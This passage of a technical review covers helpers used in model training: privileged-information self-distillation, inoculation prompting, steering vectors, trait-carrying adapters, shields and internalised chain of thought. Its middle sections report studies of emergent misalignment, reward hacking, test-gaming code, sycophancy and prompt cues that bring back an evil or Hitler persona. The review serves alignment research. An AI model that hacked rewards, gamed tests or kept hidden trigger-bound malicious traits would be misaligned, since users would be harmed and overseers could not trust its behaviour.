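A second comparison used a larger model as the teacher. When this teacher saw only the problem, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher also saw the solution, the student fell from 37.2% to 35.0%. The loss from dependence is therefore 4.2 points. The limit on attempt length cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for both students.

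The harm appeared at high token limits. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled students did about as well as the original models or better. At 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, where the original models gained most from extra reasoning, the students only matched them or did worse. The teacher's answers became much shorter when it had the solution, but they stayed accurate. The students learned to give shorter answers without having the solution that kept the teacher's accurate.

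Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause at forks, the points where several continuations were plausible. Giving the teacher the full solution cut the typical share of forks in a 4B thinking model's reasoning from 8.3% to 3.5%. A larger teacher without the solution tended to make words such as "wait" and "maybe" more likely at points of self-correction. With the solution, the same teacher made them less likely, and its students later used fewer of them. A student that doesn't have the solution needs to reconsider to find its mistakes.

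Other experiments support the loss of accuracy more firmly than they support suppressed reconsideration as its cause. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found an average loss of 2.8 points in three thinking models, but the trained models' answers were 18% longer. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that the teacher made words of reconsideration less likely whether training helped or harmed the student. When they reduced the training pressure on those words, the student's use of them hardly changed. Suppressed reconsideration may contribute to the harm, but it doesn't reliably distinguish harmful training from useful training.

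Some thinking models improve slightly instead of getting worse. In Kaur and colleagues' tests, OLMo-7B-Think went from 67.9% to 69.5% after training on a number puzzle. Li and colleagues also found small gains in some thinking models when the training attempts were short.

### How much the solution contributes

Some models, including Qwen3, can either reason at length (thinking mode) or answer directly. In the original form of self-distillation, the student answers directly during training, while the teacher uses thinking mode to score the student's attempts. The two therefore make different predictions even when the teacher isn't given a solution, and the student can learn from that difference alone.

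Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by training Qwen3-1.7B in this way while varying what the teacher saw, then testing it in thinking mode on 384 problems. The model gained 1.80 points over the starting model when the teacher saw no solution, and 1.67 when the teacher saw the final answer to a different problem. It gained 2.41 points when the teacher saw the correct final answer, 2.38 with a complete record of someone else's reasoning, and 3.10 with a polished solution.

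Compared with the proper control, the polished solution had a dependence cost of −1.30 points, meaning it left the student slightly better at working alone. This benefit is uncertain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of information tested. A second model, SmolLM3-3B, gained 2.0 points from the complete record after 50 training steps, but by step 100 it fell below its starting score both with and without the record.

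Li and colleagues found much the same with three sizes of Qwen3. The models averaged 53.5% before training, 56.2% after training with solutions and 55.4% after training without them, so most of the apparent benefit of the hidden solution came from learning across modes. Such controls are also needed because even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, as Robert and Qader point out.

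### Which information helps

A developer can give the teacher a hint, which may be a full solution, the final answer or something in between. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of hint using an 8B teacher and a 1.7B student, so this is not self-distillation. Its method also gives the hint to a second copy of the student. If the teacher and this copy still disagree, the difference probably reflects ability, and the student imitates the teacher more strongly when the teacher is confident. The table shows the student's scores on two general benchmarks, tested without hints.

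| What the teacher saw in training | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| (Student before training) | 60.4 | 35.4 |
| No hint | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Steps with the working filled in | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Short summary | 65.8 | 43.6 |
| Steps without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |

When the teacher was shown the final answer, the student turned out worse than with no hint, and on C-Eval it did worse than before training. An outline of the steps helped most. It gives the teacher a direction but still leaves it to work out the solution, so its choices resemble those of somebody solving the problem.

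This ranking does not always hold. In Kaur and colleagues' thinking models, final answers did less damage than full solutions, and Zhang and colleagues found little difference between the two. An answer contains little information, which limits how much it changes the teacher's output, but it also leaves out the steps needed to reach it. Which of these matters more seems to depend on the student and the training method.

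Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested 16 kinds of information with three students in three simulated agent environments. For the students that did not think at length, full records of successful runs usually worked better than shortened hints. Extra detail helped the thinking student less reliably and sometimes harmed it.

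The teacher's improvement turned out to be a poor guide for choosing which extra information to show it. Across the nine combinations of student and environment, the correlation between that improvement and the student's later score ranged from −0.56 to 0.96. In the household simulation ALFWorld, for example, a teacher could copy the final action from the record without carrying out the steps before it. In a simulated shop, it could read off the answer without making the required change to the database. Both shortcuts raise the teacher's score without teaching the student anything it can use.

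A better predictor of the student's later score was whether the information made the student's own tokens less likely at its mistakes than at comparable steps elsewhere. This measure correlated positively with the score in all nine combinations, though only weakly in some (correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.94).

### A hidden rule that stays the same

A student can fully learn information that only the teacher sees if that information is the same for every problem. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic in base 9, where 12 − 4 = 7. The problems never mentioned the base. Only the teacher saw solutions worked out in base 9 or, in another version, just the final answers.

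In these runs the teacher generated the practice attempts, because the student's attempts tended to stay with what it had already learned. The runs also differed in how closely the teacher followed the student. After each training step, the teacher's weights moved a fraction α of the way towards the student's, so the teacher was frozen when α = 0. The table shows the share of written calculations that were in base 9, excluding those that are also true in base 10.

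| What the teacher saw | Teacher before training | Student, α = 0 | Student, α = 0.02 | Student, α = 0.05 | Student, α = 0.10 | Student, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 18% | 7% | 20% | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| Final answer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

Even when given a solution, the original teacher did most of its arithmetic in base 10 instead of base 9, so the student could learn little from a frozen teacher. A teacher that followed the student quickly enough could build on what the student had learned. When the teacher was given only the answers, neither the teacher nor the student worked in base 9, and following the student made no difference.

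A model can write in base 9 and still get the sums wrong. At α = 0.25, accuracy fell to its starting level or below on every task in the main comparison. At the best setting, accuracy rose 51 points from 13.5%, and the model lost 2.8 points on general tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions raised accuracy by 59 points but lowered the general test score by 7.9.

The imitation gap explains why the student could learn the rule. The hidden base is 9 in every problem, so averaging the teacher's behavior over the hidden contexts still gives base 9, and the student can match it with no remaining loss. The same applies to any fixed instruction that a developer wants to move from the prompt into the weights, including a safety instruction. It does not apply to the details of one problem's solution, which the student can recover only by solving the problem.

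So privileged information seems most useful when the student could reconstruct it, either from what it sees or from a pattern that holds across the training problems. Cui and colleagues' results with image models are consistent with this, since the models took over a tool's work mainly when the picture they received contained the necessary detail. None of these language-model studies varied only whether the student could reconstruct the information, so this remains an interpretation of several partial tests.

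### Training the teacher to be easier to copy

Developers can also change how the teacher uses its information. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, did this with agents that handle customer requests and plan trips. With many leading models, outsiders can see the actions but not the reasoning, which makes ordinary fine-tuning on their outputs hard. Penaloza and colleagues gave the teacher a record of a stronger agent's successful actions, or a hint based on it, and trained the student to act without either.

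One set of weights serves as both teacher and student, and training improves both roles together. The teacher earns reward for completing the task but pays a penalty for actions that the student would be unlikely to take:

teacher's objective = reward − β × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The student then learns from the teacher's runs, giving more weight to those that earned more reward.

In the coin example, this penalty can make the teacher lift the cup even though it has the note. Suppose the student lifts the cup with probability ℓ and calls correctly once it sees the coin. The student then has probability ℓ of matching a teacher that looks first, and probability (1 − ℓ)/2 of matching one that calls at once. If ℓ is above one third, the teacher gets the same reward with a smaller penalty by looking first. If the student almost never looks, the penalty is smaller for calling at once, so the method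 works best when the student already has some tendency to behave correctly.

The method beat the common procedure of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning across several agent benchmarks and three models, even when that procedure had access to the stronger agent's full reasoning. Training the teacher first and the student afterwards worked less well. Penaloza and colleagues conclude that the information must help the teacher without pulling it too far from the student. This condition is broader than the teacher's improvement alone, which Zou and colleagues later found unreliable.

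### Small students and imperfect copies

A student can also fall short of its teacher when both see the same prompts. Yu and colleagues used this ordinary form of distillation to train a student with 0.6 billion weights from three teachers. The student averaged 26.2 points over eight benchmarks before training.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 39.1 | 31.7 |
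| 4B | 51.6 | 30.9 |
| 8B | 52.8 | 29.7 |

The student gained less from better teachers because of a capacity gap, meaning that it is too small to represent what the teacher does or starts too far from it to learn efficiently. This differs from an imitation gap, which arises when the teacher uses a hint that the student cannot see. Showing the student the hint would close the imitation gap but not the capacity gap. A larger student might close the capacity gap, but if the hint were the result of a coin flip, it would still have to guess that result.

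The third possibility is poor fidelity, where the student has the capacity and information to match its teacher but fails to do so. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues (2021) found large differences between teachers and students even when the student could in principle have matched the teacher exactly. They attributed much of this to optimisation difficulties, and found that a closer match did not always improve the student's performance on new data.

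Hossain and colleagues identify a more specific cause in current self-distillation. To keep single tokens from dominating, the usual program caps each token's contribution to the loss. A token reaches the cap when the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the student does. Beyond the cap, the loss no longer directly raises the student's probability for that token, although it is one of the tokens on which the student most needs correcting. The standard cap removed 94% to 97% of the positive part of the loss. During training, the share of positions where the smaller student and its teacher agreed on the most likely token fell from 93.2% to 88.8%. The hidden solution may account for some of that drift, but the cap could cause drift even if the student had all the information the teacher had.

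## Helpers added in training so that an unwanted trait leaves with them

An agent trained behind an action mask never learns which actions are invalid, because the mask blocks them. Developers can use the same effect when the training data contain something the model should not learn. If a helper supplies the unwanted behaviour during training, there is less pressure on the model to learn it, and the developer can remove the helper afterwards.

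If the score is how often a model shows the unwanted trait, the developer wants a large positive dependence cost on that score, which is the reverse of the usual aim. The developer also wants a dependence cost near zero on everything else the data teach.

### Leaving a shortcut to a second model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer used this idea in 2019, before today's chat models, to stop models from learning shortcuts in their training data. For example, a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another can score well by looking for the word "not" if contradictions in the data often contain it.

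Their remedy was to train a limited model that knows only the shortcut, freeze it, and then train the main model beside it. During training, a product of experts combines the two models' probabilities:

combined(c) = p(c) × b(c) / [sum over all classes k of p(k) × b(k)]

Here p(c) is the probability that the main model gives to class c, and b(c) is the probability that the biased model gives to it. Training adjusts only the main model, which is later used without the biased model.

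Suppose there are two classes, and the biased model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 while the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The gradient for the right class's logit is one minus its probability, so adding the biased model reduces the gradient from 0.5 to 0.1. When the shortcut points to the wrong class, the biased model gives the right one only 0.1, and the gradient rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

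If the shortcut is right on 90% of such examples, these pushes cancel, because the average gradient for the class the shortcut favours is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Without the biased model, the average would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the main model would learn the shortcut. The cancellation is exact only if the biased model's confidence matches how often the shortcut is right.

### Asking for the trait in the training prompt

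In inoculation prompting, the helper is an instruction rather than a second model. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, fine-tunes the model on the unchanged answers, and removes the request after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and published it in October 2025 in two papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

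Tan and colleagues began with a harmless case, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The answers were to school problems. The table shows how the model then answered other questions with a prompt describing it only as a helpful assistant.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
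|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 3% |
| Respond in Spanish | 35% | 4% |
| Write in capitals | 0% | 100% |

No training answer had either of these combinations. The model learned whichever trait the instruction had not mentioned, although rather unreliably in the second row. Adding a request to be concise raised that 35% to 75%. The comparison somewhat favours inoculation, because the model in the first row was tested with its training prompt, while the other two were tested with a new one.

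A more serious application is reducing emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues produced it in GPT-4.1 with three sets of training data: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in all three cases. The models still wrote insecure code without being asked, so the instruction had kept the fault from spreading but had not prevented the models from learning it.

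Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of flawed data. In one, every program in the training set was a hack that passed the visible test and failed on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, a Qwen model wrote correct programs more often than before training, presumably because it still learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks. In another, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had high ratings. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to this false pattern.

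They also tested whether an instruction that brings out the trait more strongly before training protects better against the trait during training. The table gives the correlation.

| Model and task | Unwanted trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, programming | Code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B, common divisors | Agreeing with a user who is wrong | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for any mention of ambiance | 0.90 |
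| Qwen 2 7B, replies on Reddit | Harassment | 0.69 |

The rule is useful for discarding weak instructions, but it doesn't reliably identify the best one. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked, while "respond as if" worked much less well.

Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula that would explain the correlation:

change in the trait = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction elicits before training)

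The change in the trait is measured without the instruction, and k is the share of the learning that carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, the model starts at 5 and the training data is at 80. Ordinary training raises the trait by 75 points. If the model is trained with an instruction that already elicits 70, only 10 points remain to be learned, and with k = 1 the model ends at 15. Training with an instruction that elicits 90 would push the model below its starting level. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was mostly close to 1.

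The same test shows that a wanted trait can also be lost. When the training data were both empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful kept the model from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the instruction also supplied much of the empathy.

The Qwen model's result doesn't fit the formula, because the instructions protected the model even though none of them made it hack any tests before training. Perhaps it learned to follow them during fine-tuning, since it had no earlier training in following instructions.

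### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so an instruction to misbehave also changes what it does during training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method with reinforcement learning in a November 2025 study of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Anthropic study, telling the model that such hacks were acceptable cut the resulting emergent misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still learned to hack.

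The instruction can also make the model more likely to try the unwanted strategies. Riché and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this. The model makes its attempts under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, and is then trained on them under a prompt that encourages it.

### Steering vectors

Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), supplies the trait inside the network. The developer records a layer's activations, the numbers it passes on, while the model writes answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite. The difference between the two averages is a vector, v. During fine-tuning, the layer's output h becomes

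h + ε × v

where ε sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with inoculation prompts on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The training answers were "evil" and, in one version, written entirely in capitals. A good method should stop the model from learning to be evil but still let it learn to write in capitals. The evil score is a judge model's rating from 0 to 100, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

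| Training | Evil score | Text in capitals | Dependence cost, evil | Dependence cost, capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 91.9 | 99.4% | – | – |
| Three inoculation prompts in rotation | 31.5 | 54.8% | 60.4 | 44.6 |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 37.5 | 50.8% | 54.4 | 48.6 |

At these settings, the helpers removed almost as much of the harmless trait as of the harmful one. Stronger settings suppressed the evil answers almost completely, but they also blocked the capitals. A single fixed prompt protects better than several in rotation. With training data that taught flattery, single prompts reduced the trait from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, while rotating three prompts reduced it only to 41.1.

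Steering can also remove a trait that the model already has. Grant and colleagues trained an already evil model further on evil data. Steering left its score 61.0 points lower than unprotected training did, while the rotating prompts made a difference of 0.7 points. Single prompts did a little better in a milder case, where they lowered the score by 4.8 points and steering lowered it by 28.2.

The gradient helps to explain the difference. Without a helper, training pushed the activations towards the evil direction. The prompts reduced that push to nearly zero, and steering reversed it. If fitting the data requires 2 units of evil and the vector adds 3, the model has to learn to contribute −1, and it still does so after the vector is removed. But this can be only part of the explanation, because when Grant and colleagues removed this component of the gradient, steering still protected the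 model, though less well, and the prompts worked as well as before.

### Adapters that carry the trait

A prompt can produce only behaviour that the model is able and willing to show on request. Riché and colleagues avoid this limit by using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. They train one adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait, then freeze it. They train a second adapter on the mixed data while the first is attached, and afterwards keep only the second.

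In one of their nine set-ups, a Llama model was trained on French answers written in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. The model could not produce the cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt could not elicit it and did not stop the model from learning it. When the model was trained with an adapter that had already learned the cipher, it learned to answer in French and did not reliably pick up the cipher, even though the training data contained no ordinary French words.

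On average across the nine set-ups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompts did. Versions with a gate, which learns when to turn the frozen adapter down, kept more of both. The results are too uncertain for Riché and colleagues to say how much better their family of methods is than the best alternatives.

### Traits that return under related prompts

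The main objection to inoculation prompting is that the trait may still be in the model and appear when a prompt cues it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The models gave misaligned answers when the prompt described them as truth-seeking, or as direct and honest. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

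Another experiment mixed 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the 90 questions carried an unusual formatting instruction. After plain fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when that formatting was present. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of them never or almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%.

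Other prompts also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the persona in up to 90% of answers from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced it at substantial rates. Which prompts bring the persona back depends on the wording used in training. After training with a different instruction, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might have, the persona returned only under prompts very close to that instruction.

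A cue can come to trigger an unwanted trait even without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with no special instruction. With 20% insecure code, the model gave practically no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them in the form of a Python string. Language models evidently tie behaviour to context quite readily, so any safeguard that is part of the context could itself become a cue, especially one as conspicuous as an inoculation prompt.

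Wanted traits can become tied to the prompt in the same way. In a 2026 post that Riché and colleagues cite, Riché and Warncke argue that a fixed training prompt can make any trait in the data conditional on it, including traits the prompt does not mention. If so, some of the apparent protection would come from testing the model under an unfamiliar prompt. The half-lost capitals in the steering comparison may be an example of a wanted trait weakened in this way.

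Adapters seem to create fewer cues that bring out the trait than inoculation prompts do. Riché and colleagues tested prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or came from the same field as the training data. All four kinds could bring out the trait in models trained with inoculation prompts. The basic adapter created no such cue in any of the three set-ups, while the version with the most gating created several weaker ones. An automated auditor searched for triggers over many conversations and also found none that made the basic adapter's models significantly worse than the original model.

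### Clean examples under other prompts

*Don't Inoculate Everything* offers a remedy that keeps the inoculation prompts. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (September 2026) point out that ordinary inoculation attaches the prompt to every example, so the model never sees how to behave without it. Their stratified method needs a small set of clean examples, 5% of the data in the main experiments, that show the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. The method repeats these examples until they fill 25% of the training positions and pairs them with varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait, some of which forbid it. The other 75% keep the inoculation prompt.

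They tested this in six set-ups, using models with 7 to 70 billion weights and three seeds each. The pairs of traits they tried to separate included technical vocabulary and harmful financial advice. In all six set-ups, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation when the prompt did not ask for it. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait than with ordinary inoculation. Emergent misalignment was also lower in the three set-ups with harmful advice.

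Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained a control model on the same examples, repeated just as often, with the inoculation prompt on all of them. It did better than ordinary inoculation and worse than the stratified method, so repetition explains some of the gain, but the choice of prompts matters too. The repeated 5% worked about as well against the unwanted trait as 25% or 50% of clean examples without repetition.

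The clean examples need careful selection, because mixed examples wrongly included in the clean set made the unwanted trait appear noticeably more often. Leaving some clean examples in the mixed set did little harm. Real data may be harder to sort than these examples, which came in matched pairs with and without the trait.

The method narrows the cue for the trait but does not delete the trait, which still appears when a prompt asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened the trait under the inoculation prompt by replacing up to half of the mixed answers under that prompt with clean ones. Its strength there fell roughly in proportion, to about half when half the answers were replaced. They could also make the trait depend mostly on a password, which a developer could strip from users' messages.

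### Less learning or conditional learning

These helpers may work in one of two ways. Either the helper leaves the model less to learn, so that little of the trait enters the weights, or the model learns the trait but associates it with the training context. In either case, the model should rarely show the trait once the helper is removed. The two explanations differ on whether an irrelevant prompt would protect the model, and on what happens when something like the helper returns.

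Random prompts hardly work, which suggests that not just any distinctive cue is enough. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, models trained with random sentences in the prompt kept 97% of the evil score of unprotected models, and those trained with neutral instructions kept 95%. A random vector of the same size left 98%. Prompts about flattery were a puzzling exception, with evil scores ranging from 12.1 to 84.0.

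Tan and colleagues varied what a prompt meant to the model while keeping its wording the same. They first taught a Qwen model that "Alice" speaks German and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." The model still spoke Spanish as Bob, so the prompt had kept the German from spreading to Bob. Without the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too. This favours the first explanation, but not decisively, because the first stage had also taught the model to switch languages by name. In a similar test with capitals, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.

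These results rule out only a crude form of conditional learning. A model might still tie a trait only to prompts that explain it, and a random sentence does not explain malice. The returning traits are direct evidence of some conditional learning, because the original model did not show them under the same prompts. Grant and colleagues also found signs of it. When they changed the system prompt between training and testing, most of the evil that had survived inoculation or steering disappeared, and scores fell for several of the irrelevant helpers.

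The loss measures how badly a model predicts the training text. On the evil data, inoculation prompts lowered it from 3.70 to 3.36, as one would expect if they leave less to learn. Steering at the strength used in the table raised it to 3.97, so steering does not protect the model by making the data easier to predict. The overshoot described above is a more plausible explanation.

The most informative experiment varied how much of the training data the prompt left unexplained. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, then trained it with that instruction on either its own answers or another model's. Its own answers should contain little that is new to it, apart from the effect of a filter that removed every answer with a word beginning with "a". With the exact training prompt, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned after training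 on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on the other model's. With similar or opposite prompts, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment.

So the two explanations probably work together. The prompt reduces how much the model learns, and the model ties much of what it still learns to the prompt. In two other models, conditional misalignment grew as the training answers became less probable under the model, which fits this account. But training on a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially and didn't help Qwen3-32B at all, so this remedy is unreliable.

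It is still unknown whether a model trained with an adapter keeps a version of the trait that works only when that adapter is attached, much as Yosinski and colleagues' network layers worked only with the layers they were trained with. No prompt would reveal such a trait after the adapter is removed. Reattaching the adapter would not settle the question, because the adapter carries the trait itself and would bring it back either way. A better test would be whether the trait is stronger with the adapter on the trained model than with the same adapter on the original model. If the developer deletes the adapter, a trait that depends on it is much less dangerous than one that a user's prompt can bring back.

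## Ways to withdraw a helper without losing what it did

Developers add inoculation prompts and adapters so that removing them also removes an unwanted trait. With most other helpers, they want the model to work as well after the removal as before. They can withdraw the helper gradually during training, transfer its function to the model piece by piece, or remove it from a trained model and retrain briefly.

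### Fading out a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compares sudden and gradual removal of a shield in six small grid worlds. In one, a rover has to cross the grid without running out of fuel. In others, an agent must get past patrolling robots or catch one before it escapes. The agent sees only part of its surroundings, so a separate program tracks every state it could be in. The shield blocks any action that would leave the agent without a guarantee that it will stay safe and be able to reach its goal.

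The shield works as an action mask. Withdrawing it went as follows:

1. For the first 1,000 episodes, the shield was always on.
2. In one version, it then went off completely. In the other, it applied with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0.
3. Whenever the shield did not apply, the agent could take a dangerous action and receive the penalty for it. In three of the tasks, the penalty was 1,000 points.

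The table shows safety violations by agents trained with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, averaged over the six tasks. The counts appear to be totals over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never shielded | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shielded throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
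| Shield withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

After a sudden switch-off, the agent still makes some of the good decisions it learned, but it has never experienced the penalties that the shield prevented, and it meets them all at once. Gradual withdrawal exposes it to a few at a time, while most of its episodes still go well. The count of 27 is low partly because the shield was still present for some of that period. The count of 5 afterwards is better evidence that the agents had learned to avoid the dangers.

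Even after the sudden switch-off, Carr and colleagues' agents committed half as many violations as agents that never had a shield, so by this measure the shield did them no lasting harm. Könighofer and colleagues' snakes did worse than their unshielded controls, but they had no time to adapt after losing the shield. Carr and colleagues' agents trained for thousands more episodes after losing theirs. They were also compared with weaker controls, because agents without a shield had few successes to learn from. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it.

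### A supervisor that gives up control

When actions are numbers, such as the thrust of an engine, a developer can withdraw a helper partially within every action. Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019), in *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, blended the actions of a learning policy with those of an existing controller, the supervisor:

executed action = k × supervisor's action + (1 − k) × learner's action

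Here k is the supervisor's share of control, which starts near 1 and falls towards 0.

Each reduction in k, the supervisor's share of control, can make the blended thrust wrong. Suppose the right thrust is 0.6 and the supervisor always proposes 0.2. When k is 0.5, the learner does best by proposing 1.0, because the blend is then 0.6. If k falls to 0.4, the same proposals produce 0.68. The learner has adapted to both the supervisor's error and k, and by itself it would apply a thrust of 1.0.

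Zhang and colleagues address this by training a second copy of the learner, called the pioneer. Before each reduction in k, the pioneer learns to reproduce recent successful blended actions at the next, smaller value. In the example, it would learn to propose 0.87, which keeps the blend at 0.6. The pioneer then replaces the learner.

They tested this on a simulated lunar lander, cutting k by 6% every four episodes, so it fell below 0.01 after 300 episodes. Without the pioneer, the score dropped sharply once k was below 0.47, which this schedule reaches after about 50 episodes, and then slowly recovered. With the pioneer, the average score stayed above 200, which counts as a successful landing. However, each condition has only one learning curve, so chance may explain some of the difference.

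The supervisor's quality limited what the learner achieved. With a supervisor that averaged about 100 points, the blended policy scored only 130 to 160 after 300 episodes. In a pendulum task where 950 points count as success, a supervisor scoring 255 produced a policy only slightly better than itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a poor supervisor seldom holds the pendulum near upright, so the learner spends much of its practice on unimportant states.

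### Moving written reasoning into the network

Language models often answer more accurately if they write out intermediate steps first. These steps act as a helper, because the training examples supply them and the model can read its earlier steps while it writes the next. They also take time to write. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to do without them:

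1. Train the model to write the full working and then the answer. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360.
2. Delete tokens from the start of the working in the training examples, at a rate of eight per pass through the data, and continue fine-tuning.
3. After each deletion, reset the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, because its record of past gradients no longer fits the task.
4. Continue until only the question and the answer remain.

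The table gives the percentage of multiplication problems that GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights, answered correctly.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written working throughout | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No working at any time | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Working removed step by step | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

On nine-digit numbers, the model that internalised the steps scored 99 points higher than a model that never saw any working, which learned nothing useful (a dependence cost of −99 points). It was also 11 times as fast as the model that wrote the steps out.

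Results on school word problems were more modest. Mistral 7B solved 68% with written working, 51% after the working was removed step by step, and 38% when it never used working. For the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, the figures were 74%, 31% and 28%, so removing the working lost almost all of its benefit.

The procedure is also fragile. Removing 16 tokens per pass instead of eight prevented the seven-digit model from learning the task. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not internalise all the steps, although a version that still wrote out some of them was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as writing out every step.

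### What the written steps had taught

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) later clarified why gradual removal succeeds where direct training fails. A two-layer network reached 100% accuracy on four-digit multiplication with gradual removal, but about 1% with direct training. A 12-layer network trained directly did no better, so size was not the obstacle.

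Each middle digit of a product depends on many pairs of digits and on the carries from earlier columns. The network trained directly quickly learned the first two digits and the last, then one more, but got stuck on the rest. The network trained with stepwise removal learned a workable method. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the ones it needed.

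Bai and colleagues then trained the small network without written working, but had it also predict the running total for each column. It reached 99% accuracy. The network had therefore always been capable of the calculation, but it needed a training signal that led it to the intermediate results.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, analysed how quickly this signal weakens. Suppose an answer depends on r inputs jointly, so that no smaller group of them reveals anything about it, and the model has to pick them out of a text of m tokens. In their simplified model, the useful part of the gradient shrinks in proportion to m^(−r), and the number of examples needed grows roughly as

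m^(2(r − 1))

When a model writes out its steps, each step may need to combine only two inputs. If the model skips a step and has to combine four at once, the exponent relating required data to text length rises from 2 to 6. For a text of 100 tokens, that multiplies the required data by 100 million.

Gradual removal can avoid this jump, because the model already computes the deleted results internally when it learns the next step. Huang, Zhu and colleagues prove this in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) for parity, the task of telling whether a hidden selection of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Their schedule removes one level of the calculation at a time, so 16 relevant bits need four stages instead of 15. In a matching experiment, the error jumped at each new stage and then returned almost to zero, and the final network was 100% accurate.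 But Huang and colleagues had fixed parts of the network in advance to match the structure of the solution, so ordinary networks may still fail to find it.

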